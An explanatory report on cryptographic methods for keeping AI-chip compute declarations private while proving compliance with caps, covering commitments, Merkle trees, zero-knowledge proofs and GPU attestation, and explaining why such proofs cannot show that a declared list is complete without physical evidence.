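# Binding cryptographic compute declarations to physical hardware

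## Compute declarations and the cryptography that keeps them private

A compute declaration is a list of the AI chips that a state or company, the declaring party, claims to have, with their type, site and period. AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. The declaring party may have reason to falsify the list. The verifier, which checks it, may be another state, an inspectorate or a regulator.

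A party can declare its list of chips without revealing it. Standard cryptography lets the party hand over the list in sealed form, reveal individual entries later, and prove facts about the whole list, such as that the total is under an agreed cap. Checking that the sealed list matches the chips in the buildings is a separate and harder problem.

### Who declares chips, and to whom

Chip declarations between rival states have so far only been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each party would have 120 days to give a technical body a register of every chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers,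 and each party would update it at least every 90 days. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. The draft cites START I, the 1991 arms treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms, as a precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a similar duty to declare chips and extends it to the machines that make them.

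A list of declared chips is a starting point for checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which a state reports its chips, inspectors count them, and cameras are then used to check that they stay in place. Companies can also make declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers and cloud providers declare what they own and, separately, what they use it for. It argues that a registry of individual chips makes verification easier but is not strictly necessary.

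Export controls already produce rough, partial declarations. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires a licence wherever a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is roughly 760 chips at the H100's rating, and someone has to total them across linked sites. Exporters cannot plead ignorance, because the rule presumes they knew if the data centre will not supply enough information about its customers, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

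Malaysia is also drafting disclosure requirements. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that applicants to build data centres would disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips they bring in. The government currently knows very little about chip imports. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes the trade minister telling Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips."

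Caps on a whole stock of chips are rarer. The nearest legal example was the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. For many countries, it presumed approval of chip exports only up to a per-country cap, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the size of training runs but not the number of chips. Still, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think it plausible that an agreement would restrict the size, quantity and location of large computing facilities. A cap is also the simplest rule to test a declaration against.

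Suppose a state has joined an agreement that allows each party 110,000 chips. It declares 100,000 chips at 40 sites but owns 130,000, so 30,000 are undeclared and its true stock exceeds the cap by 20,000. Hiding that many chips is plausible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms, concludes that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents when an owner actively conceals them.

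### Why the list is sensitive

The classic statement of the difficulty comes from nuclear disarmament. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) discusses the American demand that North Korea declare all its weapons, sites and materials at the outset. To North Korea, such a declaration was a target list, handed over before anyone knew whether the talks would succeed.

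The comparison between chips and warheads has limits. Baker and colleagues rate a declaration of ownership as much less sensitive than a declaration of use, which would contain an AI company's models and algorithms. They grant that an adversary could pick military targets from a list of sites, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were. However, Scher and colleagues say one benefit of gathering chips at declared sites is that other parties could disable them more easily if the owner broke the agreement. This gives states some reason to be careful about disclosing locations.

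Larger data centres have less secrecy to protect. Scher and colleagues note that those above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that the press has reported on many of them. They are unsure whether anyone could find a site of 1,000 chips. The sites in the example average 2,500 chips, near the uncertain end, so a plain list could well reveal things a rival did not know. The total is also worth hiding because it shows how much computing power the state has and how much more it can add under the cap.

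Companies have commercial reasons to keep their compute declarations private. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* cites an analyst who said that most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that the immediate priority is a secure and confidential reporting mechanism. Cryptography can provide much of that mechanism.

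### Hashes and salted commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Its output for "abc" begins ba7816bf. Anyone who runs the function on the same text gets the same string, but changing one letter gives an unrelated string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues estimate that finding such a pair by brute force takes about $2^{n/2}$ evaluations for a hash of *n* bits. For SHA-256 that is $2^{128}$, far more than any computer can perform.

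No one knows how to run the function backwards either, but a plain hash hides a text only if the text is hard to guess, and entries in a chip declaration are easy to guess. Suppose the state publishes the hash of "Site 17: 2,500 chips". The verifier can hash "Site 17: 0 chips", "Site 17: 1 chips" and so on up to 100,000, and look for a match, which takes a laptop less than a second. Coordinates can be guessed the same way. The grid that Philippe and colleagues lay over North Korea, at a resolution of one arc-minute, has only 151,200 points. Even coordinates and chip count together make only about 15 billion combinations, and a modern graphics card computes billions of hashes a second. Serial numbers are also guessable if the maker issues them in a known pattern.

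The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the declaring party mixes in before it hashes. With salt *r* and entry *m*, the party publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where *H* is the hash function and the bars mean that the two strings stand end to end. The string *c* is a commitment. To open it, the party reveals *r* and *m*, and the verifier hashes them and compares.

A good commitment is *hiding* and *binding*. Hiding means that a verifier who correctly guesses "2,500 chips" cannot confirm the guess while the party keeps *r* secret, because the verifier would also have to guess a 256-bit random number. Binding means that the party cannot later open the same *c* as "Site 17: 2,000 chips", because it would need a second salt that produces the same hash.

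Philippe and colleagues add refinements that matter when the two parties are adversaries. The verifier contributes a random number to each commitment, which shows that the declaring party made the commitment after receiving that number. Each side can also name a hash function it trusts, and the two functions can be combined so that the result is secure if either one is. This protects against a weakness being found in one of them, as happened with SHA-1, an older function for which researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash. Specialists had expected that for years, and there was time to move to a stronger function.

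### Opening one entry out of many

A single commitment to the whole declaration would force the state to reveal everything or nothing. A Merkle tree avoids this. Take four sites with salted commitments *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The state hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results together:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(A \,\|\, B) \,\|\, H(C \,\|\, D)\big)$$

It publishes only the root. To open the fourth site, it reveals that site's entry and salt, together with *C* and the hash of the pair *A*, *B*. The verifier rebuilds *D*, then the right-hand pair, then the root, and checks the result against the published string. The verifier learns nothing about the first three sites, but it does see the commitment *C*. This is another reason to salt every entry, because without a salt the verifier could test guesses about the third site against *C*.

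For 40 sites, the state would pad the tree to 64 places with empty entries, and each opening would take six neighbouring hashes. With one entry per chip, 100,000 entries fit into a tree of 17 levels, and each opening takes 17 hashes, which is still only a few hundred bytes.

Philippe and colleagues use a tree with a place for every point on the map grid. Most of the roughly 151,200 places are empty, since only 100 to 200 sites are expected, but every point has a place either way, so the root does not reveal how many sites there are. If the verifier suspects a particular spot, it names the coordinates, and the declaring party opens that place to show whether it had listed a site there. Entries can also have layers. The outer layer gives the kind of facility and its status, and the inner layer, which holds the inventory, stays sealed until shortly before an inspection.

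### Signatures and certificate chains

A root doesn't show who published it, so the state adds a digital signature. The state keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature was made with that private key for that exact message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A state that signs its root cannot later disown it. If each quarter's signed declaration also includes the hash of the previous one, as Philippe and colleagues suggest, the state cannot quietly replace an old declaration either, because the chain of hashes in the later declarations would no longer match.

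The verifier still has to know whose public key it is using. It can learn this from a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Certificates can form a chain. In the example, a national root key might sign a certificate for the technology ministry's key, the ministry might sign one for its data-centre agency, and the agency might sign the declaration. A verifier that received the national public key by hand when the parties made the agreement can check every signature in the chain. Chip makers build the same kind of chain from a company key to a key inside each chip. This is the basis of attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own identity and state.

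A certificate chain is only as trustworthy as its first key, because whoever controls that key can certify any other key, including one for an agency or chip that does not exist.

### Proving that the total is under the cap

A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the sealed numbers satisfy the rule. Such a proof convinces a verifier that committed data meet a stated condition, without revealing anything else about the data. Here the condition is that the 40 site counts add up to no more than 110,000.

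One construction uses a commitment made with arithmetic in place of a hash, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen devised. The two sides agree on a very large group of numbers in which multiplication eventually wraps around, and on two members of it, *g* and *h*, such that nobody knows which power of *g* gives *h*. The commitment to a count *m* with salt *r* is $g^m h^r$. It hides and binds as before, and it has one further virtue, which is that commitments add up. For a site with 3,000 chips and another with 2,000,

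$$g^{3000}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{2000}h^{r_2} = g^{5000}h^{r_1+r_2}$$

which is a commitment to 5,000. The verifier can multiply all 40 site commitments and so obtain a commitment to the national total without learning a single count. It then divides $g^{110000}$ by the result, which gives a commitment to the headroom, the cap minus the total.

The state must then prove that the headroom is not negative. It writes the headroom as 17 binary digits, commits to each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the headroom. Seventeen binary digits can only express numbers from 0 to 131,071. With a declared total of 100,000, the headroom is 10,000, or 00010011100010000, and the proof succeeds. If the state had entered its true stock of 130,000, the headroom would be −20,000. In wrap-around arithmetic, that becomes a number about 256 binary digits long, which is too long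 to write in 17, so the proof would fail.

The state can prove that a hidden digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. The digit's commitment is a power of *h* if the digit is 0, and becomes one when divided by *g* if the digit is 1. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the state must answer for both cases, using two partial challenges that add up to the verifier's. The state can fake the answer for one case by choosing its partial challenge before the verifier sends anything. The other partial challenge is then fixed by the verifier's challenge, and the state can answer it only if that case is true. The verifier cannot tell which answer was faked.

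The state must give the same kind of proof for every site. Otherwise it could declare minus 20,000 chips at one site to bring an excessive total under the cap.

### Two senses of "binding"

Cryptographers call a commitment binding because it holds a party to what it declared. Once the state in the example has published a root, it cannot change the declared number of chips at Site 17 from 2,500 to 2,000, or the number of sites from 40 to 39, without the verifier noticing when the entries are opened.

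Arms controllers need a different kind of binding, between the declaration and the physical chips. The entry for Site 17 has to correspond to 2,500 chips in a building, and the cap is meaningful only if there are no undeclared chips elsewhere. Salts and hashes can't establish either fact. That requires an anchor, which is evidence from outside the declaration that connects an entry, or the whole list, to physical chips. Examples include a signed reply from the chip, an inspector's count, and a factory's shipping record.

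The example state is bound in the first sense but not the second. It committed to 100,000 chips and will open any entry on request. Its proof that the total is under 110,000 is valid because the proof covers only the chips it declared, and the state left out another 30,000.

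## Why a valid proof can rest on false data

The state in the example owns 130,000 chips but has proved that its total is under 110,000. The proof has no flaw that better cryptography could fix, and any proof of this kind would pass. Three premises explain why.

A valid proof can rest on false data because it shows only that the committed numbers meet the condition. Cryptographers call this guarantee soundness, and it holds here because the 40 committed counts do add up to 100,000. But the declaring state chose those counts, and the protocol takes no input from the chips. The state computes every message from a file on its own computer, and no data centre, factory or inspector contributes anything. The proof is therefore only about the file, and it would be valid however many chips the state owns.

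### What the verifier cannot tell apart

The same argument has a sharper mathematical form. Let *D* be the declared list, *N* the number of chips the state owns, and *r* and *s* the random numbers that the state and the verifier draw during the protocol. If every message depends only on *D*, *r*, *s* and the messages before it, then *D*, *r* and *s* determine the whole exchange, and *N* appears nowhere in it. The verifier decides on the basis of that exchange, so

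$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid D,\ N = 100{,}000] = \Pr[\text{accept} \mid D,\ N = 130{,}000]$$

An honest state with 100,000 chips must be able to pass, or the protocol is useless. If it passes 999 times in 1,000, so does a state that has 130,000 chips but submits the same list. If the verifier tightens the test until it rejects the cheating state half the time, the test will also reject the honest state half the time.

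The equation holds for any hash function, key length or number of rounds. Even a verifier who could break the commitments and read every entry would learn only what is on the list. Asking for more detail helps only if the verifier can compare it with something the state did not write, such as a supplier's invoice. Otherwise, the state could fabricate 100,000 rows of serial numbers, rack positions and delivery dates.

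The equation fails only if at least one message depends on the chips and the state cannot produce that message without them. Temperature readings from every rack meet the first condition but not the second, because a state that controls the thermometers can make up the readings.

Omitted chips are even harder to detect. The example state does own the 100,000 chips on its list. Suppose each of them holds a secret key and signs a fresh message from the verifier. All 100,000 signatures are genuine and exactly what an honest state would send. The other 30,000 chips still play no part in the exchange, so the two probabilities remain equal. Evidence from declared chips alone can't show that the list is complete, even if it shows that every entry is true.

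### Four ways for a list to be false

A reliable declaration needs correctness, uniqueness, completeness and freshness, and a party can violate any of them without disturbing the proof.

Correctness means every entry describes a real chip of the stated type, at the stated place and time. Suppose the state lists 2,500 chips at Site 17 but has moved them to a military base. The total is still 100,000 and the proof still passes, but inspectors at Site 17 are monitoring an empty hall. The state could also list newer, faster chips as H100s, which matters if the cap limits computing power rather than the number of chips.

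Uniqueness means that no chip is counted twice, either within one party's declaration or across two parties' declarations. Under a cap, double counting would only hurt the state, because it raises the declared total. But it helps a party that must show it still has its chips. Suppose an export licence obliges the state to keep 5,000 chips at Sites 17 and 18, and it secretly resells half of them. It can list the remaining 2,500 twice. A zero-knowledge proof could show that all 5,000 listed serial numbers are different, but the state can pass that test by inventing serial numbers for the 2,500 duplicate entries. Two allied states could also share one stock of chips and each declare it as their own.

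Completeness means that every chip that should be declared has an entry. The running example lacks this property because 30,000 chips are missing. The agreement determines which chips should be declared. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for instance, a cluster with no more capacity than 16 H100s needs no entry.

Freshness means that the entries describe the chips as they are during the period the declaration covers. Suppose the state counted 100,000 chips in March, took delivery of 30,000 more in April, and filed the March list again in June with new salts. In the scheme of Philippe and colleagues, the verifier contributes a random number, which would show that the state sealed the list in June but not that anyone counted the chips then. The stale list is also incomplete, but freshness needs separate treatment because even a perfect inspection loses its value once the chips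 can move.

### The oracle problem

Blockchains, like other digital systems, have the same gap, which blockchain developers call the oracle problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly alter past records, and an oracle is a service that supplies it with facts from outside. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives the example of a buyer who pays for a physical item in cryptocurrency. The ledger records the payment, but nobody can tell from the ledger alone whether the seller shipped the item. A faulty sensor can also supply false readings, which the ledger will then preserve.

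Treaties on a blockchain could also rest on false data. *Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) considers a non-aggression pact in which a program automatically pays the victim from the aggressor's deposit. The program can process only what is on the ledger, so someone both states trust has to report the attack. Sensors could report it instead, but then both states would have to trust whoever runs them.

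Later work has not removed the need for trust. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) still describes a contradiction between needing trusted outside data and aiming for a system that requires no trust. For zero-knowledge proofs, *Deploying ZKP Frameworks with Real-World Data* (2023) lists the authenticity of input data as an open challenge. One of its remedies is to have several trusted organisations produce the data jointly, which spreads the trust among them.

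Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved a theorem about a related case. The verifier's job is easier there than in the chip example, because it can look up outside facts. Those facts might be a table of random zeros and ones, far too large to search. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros and wants to keep the row's label secret. A dishonest prover can pick any row and run the honest prover's program as if that row contained only zeros. Its messages are then exactly those an honest prover would send if the row really were all zeros. The verifier can catch the dishonest prover only by looking up that row in the real table, so any check that works reveals the secret label to the verifier.

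The theorem concerns random tables, so it does not prove that every check on chips must leak information. Still, a verifier who wants to check whether a building holds 2,500 chips has to know which building to visit. Chiesa and colleagues also show that if whoever answers the look-ups signs each answer, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds suitable signed answers, without revealing the row to the verifier. The verifier then has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to guard the signing key. The signer also sees the secret queries. For chips, the signature could come from an inspector or from a key inside the chip.

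### Borrowed coins and missing debts

Cryptocurrency exchanges hold customers' coins and want to show that they could pay everyone back. After the exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, several others published the addresses of their coins as a "proof of reserves", according to *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023).

Some versions use almost the same mathematics as the proof about the chip cap. *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) describes one called Provisions. The exchange makes Pedersen commitments to its coins and to each customer's balance, and commits to the binary digits of the balances. It then proves that assets minus debts is zero or more.

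The two sides of that subtraction rest on very different evidence. Anyone can look up an address's balance on the Bitcoin ledger, and only someone with the private key can sign for those coins. The exchange therefore can't invent coins, but it can borrow them. Two exchanges can each pass a one-time proof with the same coins by lending them to each other, which is a failure of uniqueness. Provisions has an optional step in which an exchange shows that its assets don't overlap with another's, but this presumably helps only among exchanges that take part.

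No public ledger records what a cryptocurrency exchange owes. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024), an exchange can leave accounts out of the Merkle tree of its debts and still produce a mathematically valid proof. It can also move its assets as soon as the proof is done. In *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), staff of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, warned investors that proof-of-reserve reports give no meaningful assurance, because the procedures probably cover neither debts nor borrowed assets and apply to a single moment.

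Chips under a cap resemble an exchange's debts, because the party declaring them gains by leaving some out and no public record exists to contradict it. An exchange's customers can at least look for their own balance in the tree and complain if it is missing. No customer would notice a missing chip. The nearest equivalent is a check against the seller, in which a verifier could compare the seller's deliveries with the declaration.

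### North Korea's hundred grams

North Korea's first nuclear declaration shows how outside evidence can expose a false list. On 4 May 1992, North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, an initial report on its nuclear material. North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in spring 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) notes that this is too little for a bomb.

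If North Korea had sealed that figure in a commitment, it could have given a valid zero-knowledge proof that its plutonium was below any limit over 100 grams. IAEA inspectors collected samples of plutonium and waste and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. The isotope plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place. According to Albright, the wipes pointed to distinct separation efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

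A second test compared the product with the waste. If both came from the same rods, the plutonium in them should have had the same mix of isotopes, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. The inspectors now had strong evidence that the declaration was false, although they had not found any undeclared plutonium.

The inspectors could not tell how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) left open whether the additional plutonium amounted to "grams or kilograms". Albright describes two explanations the inspectors considered. In one, North Korea had processed more fuel from a small research reactor, which would add a few tens of grams at most. In the other, it had taken more rods from its larger reactor and might have several kilograms. North Korea replied that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the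 newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

To settle the matter, the IAEA asked to see two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Satellite photographs taken over several years showed that someone had covered one with earth and turned the lower storey of the other into a basement. North Korea refused access, saying they were military sites. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance.

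The comparison with chips is imperfect because plutonium and its waste carry traces of how much processing took place, while an H100 carries no trace of how many others its owner bought. A verifier would therefore learn much less about undeclared chips by sampling declared ones, which favours a chip smuggler.

### Fixing the lie before inspectors arrive

Defenders of commitments can fairly reply that the purpose of a commitment is to fix a party's account before inspectors arrive, not to find hidden chips. The party then can't adjust its account to whatever the inspectors find. But a plain written declaration does the same. The IAEA, for example, had North Korea's report in readable form before it took the first sample. The advantage of a commitment is that a state may be willing to make one even if it would refuse to hand over a readable list.

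Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow for that stage. Their one-arc-minute grid of North Korea has 151,200 points, and each point has its own place in the Merkle tree, whether or not it holds a site. The point's two coordinates, written as nine binary digits each, give the path from the root to that place, with each digit selecting one of two branches.

A site's coordinates determine its place on the map, so a state can easily prove that a site is absent by opening that one place, without revealing anything about the rest. With an ordinary list of 40 sealed sites, it would have to open all 40 entries or construct a further proof to show that a certain warehouse is not among them.

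If a suspicious verifier asks about a place that contains a site, both sides wait for a scheduled inspection. If the place is empty, the state must accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. Philippe and colleagues expect the risk of exposure to give the state a reason to file a complete list from the start.

The method would work for a larger country. A box around China at the same resolution has about eight million points, which an ordinary computer can handle. But each square is roughly a mile across, and a city can have several data centres in that space, so an entry would have to name each building.

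Suppose the example state keeps 20,000 of its undeclared chips at eight unlisted sites and the other 10,000 in extra racks at declared sites. The map helps with the unlisted sites if the verifier already suspects them, but it doesn't help with the extra racks until someone counts the chips there. It also gives the verifier no power to enter a site if the state refuses, as North Korea did.

The escrow plan relies on inspections to confirm that the listed items are present, and inspectors could attach tags to the items as they go. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) describes an earlier version without tags, in which the state opens selected entries and inspectors compare them with the inventory they find at the site. How many sites they must visit is a sampling problem.

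### Warhead passports and the missing tag

A later scheme, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025), gives each warhead a "passport", a chain of sealed records kept throughout its life. Each record contains the time, place, status, operation, staff and identifiers of some components, along with the hash of the previous record. Whenever someone moves or services the warhead, the owner commits to a new record and proves in zero knowledge that the change obeys the treaty's rules. One example rule requires a certain rail journey to take between 72 and 80 hours. In tests of a prototype, a proof took about 33 minutes to generate and less than 25 milliseconds to check. At agreed intervals, the other side can pick records and ask to see particular fields.

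These challenges open records without requiring anyone to show a warhead. The passport also has no field for a physical tag, because fixing any kind of sensor to a warhead would violate safety and security rules, according to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* by Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), who developed the wider verification plan around the passport. Its identifier is virtual and comes from the warhead's recorded history. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) also warn that host states may reject standard tags, and they revive the idea of a "buddy tag", a token that stands beside each warhead without touching it.

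The passport depends on each country's own inventory database instead of a tag. Perry and Zhukov call these databases "private ground truths" and acknowledge that any verification system relies on accurate data. They argue that the United States and Russia have good reason to keep accurate records, because errors could lead to lost or stolen warheads and foreign satellites might expose false records.

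This is a good reason to think the databases are accurate, but a weaker reason to think a state would commit to everything in them. A state could keep perfect records of 130,000 chips for its own use and export only 100,000 rows to the verifier, without needing a second database of invented chips. The treaty rules do make some lies harder, since a false record has to fit plausibly with the records before and after it for years, but a state that leaves an item out altogether has no false record to maintain.

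Pomper and colleagues therefore look for outside evidence. They would put sensors on the forklifts and railcars that move warheads and on the storage gates they pass through, then compare the readings with the passports. They also provide for inspections of suspect sites, and analyse how a state might produce undeclared warheads or move them through the monitored system. Their plan relies on warheads existing in a "closed system". Nobody can keep a warhead for long without certified lifting gear, guards and climate control, so a state would have to build a second set of these to maintain a secret stockpile.

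### What a commitment adds and what needs an anchor

Suppose an inspector finds 2,500 chips in a warehouse after the state has opened its entry for that location as empty. The signed root and the opened entry prove to any third party that the declaration omitted the warehouse. Without this commitment, the state could produce an amended list and insist that it had registered the site all along. The verifier also has reason to doubt the other entries, because the same party sealed them at the same time. Commitments can also help an honest party. Glaser and Philippe point out that a state that sealed its records early could later open them to demonstrate the history of a particular weapon.

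An inspector needs an anchor to find the warehouse or confirm that the chips at a declared site exist, because a commitment can't help with either. A chip's signature could help show that its entry is correct, and a new challenge each quarter would help keep the evidence fresh. If the verifier can compare the chips' keys across all declarations, it can also look for duplicates. To check that the list is complete, it needs evidence gathered independently of the list, which is why Baker and colleagues treat detecting undeclared clusters as a separate goal.

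Chips are easier than warheads to link to a declaration because their makers can build an identifying key into the silicon, and no safety rule forbids it. But chips are also easier to hide, because they travel as ordinary freight and run in ordinary buildings. A state hiding 30,000 of them would need power and cooling, but no special cranes or armed escorts.

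## Tying an entry to a chip through attestation

Nvidia already builds a secret key for attestation into each of its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most companies use for AI). A declaring party could use statements signed with these keys to show that each entry on its list corresponds to a real chip.

Nvidia developed the feature for customers who need to protect their data on other people's machines. Before a bank uploads anything to a GPU it rents in a cloud data centre, it wants to know that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. Nvidia describes GPU attestation as cryptographic proof of both.

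### From the factory key to the signed reply

Nvidia has published few details of its attestation process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it on H100s, partly by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. The process begins at manufacture, when Nvidia burns a different secret identity key into fuses in each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a similar fused key in Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

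When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It then mixes its secret with hashes of the firmware to produce a second pair of keys, the attestation keys, so different firmware leads to different attestation keys. The chip signs a certificate for these keys with its identity key.

The verifier sends the chip a new random number as a challenge. The chip puts this number into a report on its own state, which includes 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs the report with its private attestation key. The verifier would reject a recording of an earlier reply because it would contain the wrong number.

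To check the reply, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key, through the identity key and two intermediate certificates, to Nvidia's root key. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised computer could supply a false one. It also compares the hashes in the report with the values Nvidia publishes for each firmware version. Finally, it asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. The service answers in real time, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*.

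The certificates may never expire in practice. Intel runs an attestation service that passes GPU checks on to Nvidia, and its documentation shows a sample result in which a chip's certificates are valid until 31 December 9999 (Intel, 2026). A stolen key would therefore keep working until Nvidia was told of the theft and revoked the certificate. A state that had extracted a key from one of its own chips would have no reason to report it.

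### Which chips can attest

Nvidia's attestation service has supported the H100, a Hopper-generation chip, since July 2023 and the Blackwell generation since January 2025. Nvidia now lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as supporting confidential computing, the protected operating mode that includes attestation. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, had only a proof of concept, according to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC*.

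Large owners can also automate the checks. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for whole fleets of GPUs. Nvidia offers it free to owners of its data-centre chips and runs the integrity checks daily or on demand. The service also monitors Hopper chips but can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

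| Generation | Example | Attestation | Automated fleet attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Proof of concept | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Since July 2023 | No, monitoring only |
| Blackwell | B200 | Since January 2025 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPU | Yes | Yes |

A state with 100,000 H100s would therefore need its own procedure. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so checking them all would take at least 12,500 requests, though separate servers can send them in parallel. More inconveniently, at least one of Intel's tools works only if confidential computing is switched on, and Gu and colleagues note that changing the mode takes effect only when the GPU resets. An owner who runs H100s in the ordinary mode might have to interrupt the GPUs' work to answer a challenge, and would probably want to schedule this with other maintenance.

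### A private version for 100,000 chips

In the usual procedure, Nvidia's hosted service collects each GPU's unique identity and the user's IP address, so a state that used it would give Nvidia much of the list it wanted to seal. The state could instead collect the signed replies itself and prove in zero knowledge that they are valid. The following construction is an illustration assembled from standard cryptographic parts.

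The entry for chip *i* commits to the chip's public identity key $k_i$, its type and its site, with a salt $r_i$:

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, k_i \,\|\, \text{type}_i \,\|\, \text{site}_i)$$

The state puts all 100,000 commitments into a Merkle tree and publishes the signed root. Only then does the verifier publish its random challenge *q*. Every declared chip signs a report that contains *q*. The state keeps the reports and sends the verifier a proof that:

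- Nvidia certified every committed key, for a chip of the stated type
- no two committed keys are the same
- the chip behind every key signed a report containing *q*
- the number of entries is no more than 110,000.

Each key is a long number, so the state can prove that the keys are all different by sorting the entries in ascending order and proving that every key is larger than the one before it. For 100,000 entries, this takes 99,999 comparisons. If a chip appeared twice, its key would be repeated and at least one comparison would fail.

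The entries have to commit to identity keys rather than attestation keys, because a chip's fused identity key stays the same while its attestation key depends on the firmware. If entries committed to attestation keys, a state could start one chip with two firmware versions, obtain two attestation keys with valid certificates, and fill two entries with that one chip.

The state also has to commit to its list before the verifier publishes *q*. Otherwise, it could gather replies from any chips it could reach that day and then write a list to match. Committing first forces it to name particular chips and reach every one of them when the challenge comes. The chips can't have signed in advance, because nobody knew *q* until then.

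A verifier usually asks Nvidia whether a particular chip's certificate has been revoked, but revocation checks here need a different method. Nvidia could publish a signed list of all revoked keys in ascending order. The state would then prove that each of its own keys falls between two neighbouring keys on the list, and so is not on it.

### The cost of the proof

A proof about 100,000 chips involves about 300,000 signatures. For each chip, the state has to show that the attestation key signed the report, that the identity key signed the attestation key's certificate, and that Nvidia signed the identity key's certificate. The certificates higher up the chain are presumably shared by many chips, so the state can handle them once.

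Ordinary software checks a signature in well under a second. Proving in zero knowledge that a signature is valid takes far longer, because chip signatures typically use arithmetic in a different number system from the one the proof uses. If a server needed ten seconds per signature, which is an assumed figure, it would take about 35 days to process all 300,000, and 100 servers would take a little over eight hours. At a minute per signature, 100 servers would take about two days.

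A state with 100,000 AI chips has enough computing power to prove their signatures once a quarter. Because each chip's signatures are independent of the others, the state can divide the work between servers and then combine the results into one short proof. Even if each chip took 33 minutes, as a proof did in the warhead passport prototype, 1,000 servers would finish all 100,000 in about 55 hours. The verifier has little work to do, as in that prototype.

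A less demanding option is to prove only part of the statement. After the state has published its root, the verifier could choose 300 of the 100,000 entries at random and ask the state to reveal their certificates and signed replies, while the other 99,700 stay sealed. If 1,000 of the 100,000 entries were false, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

Sampling is much worse at finding duplicates. If the state listed 1,000 chips twice, a sample of 300 would contain both copies of the same chip less than 1% of the time. The state should therefore also prove in zero knowledge that all its keys are different, which only requires comparing numbers and avoids the computationally heavy signatures. If the state invented 1,000 keys for the duplicates to pass that test, those entries would have no valid certificates, and the sample would probably expose at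 least one.
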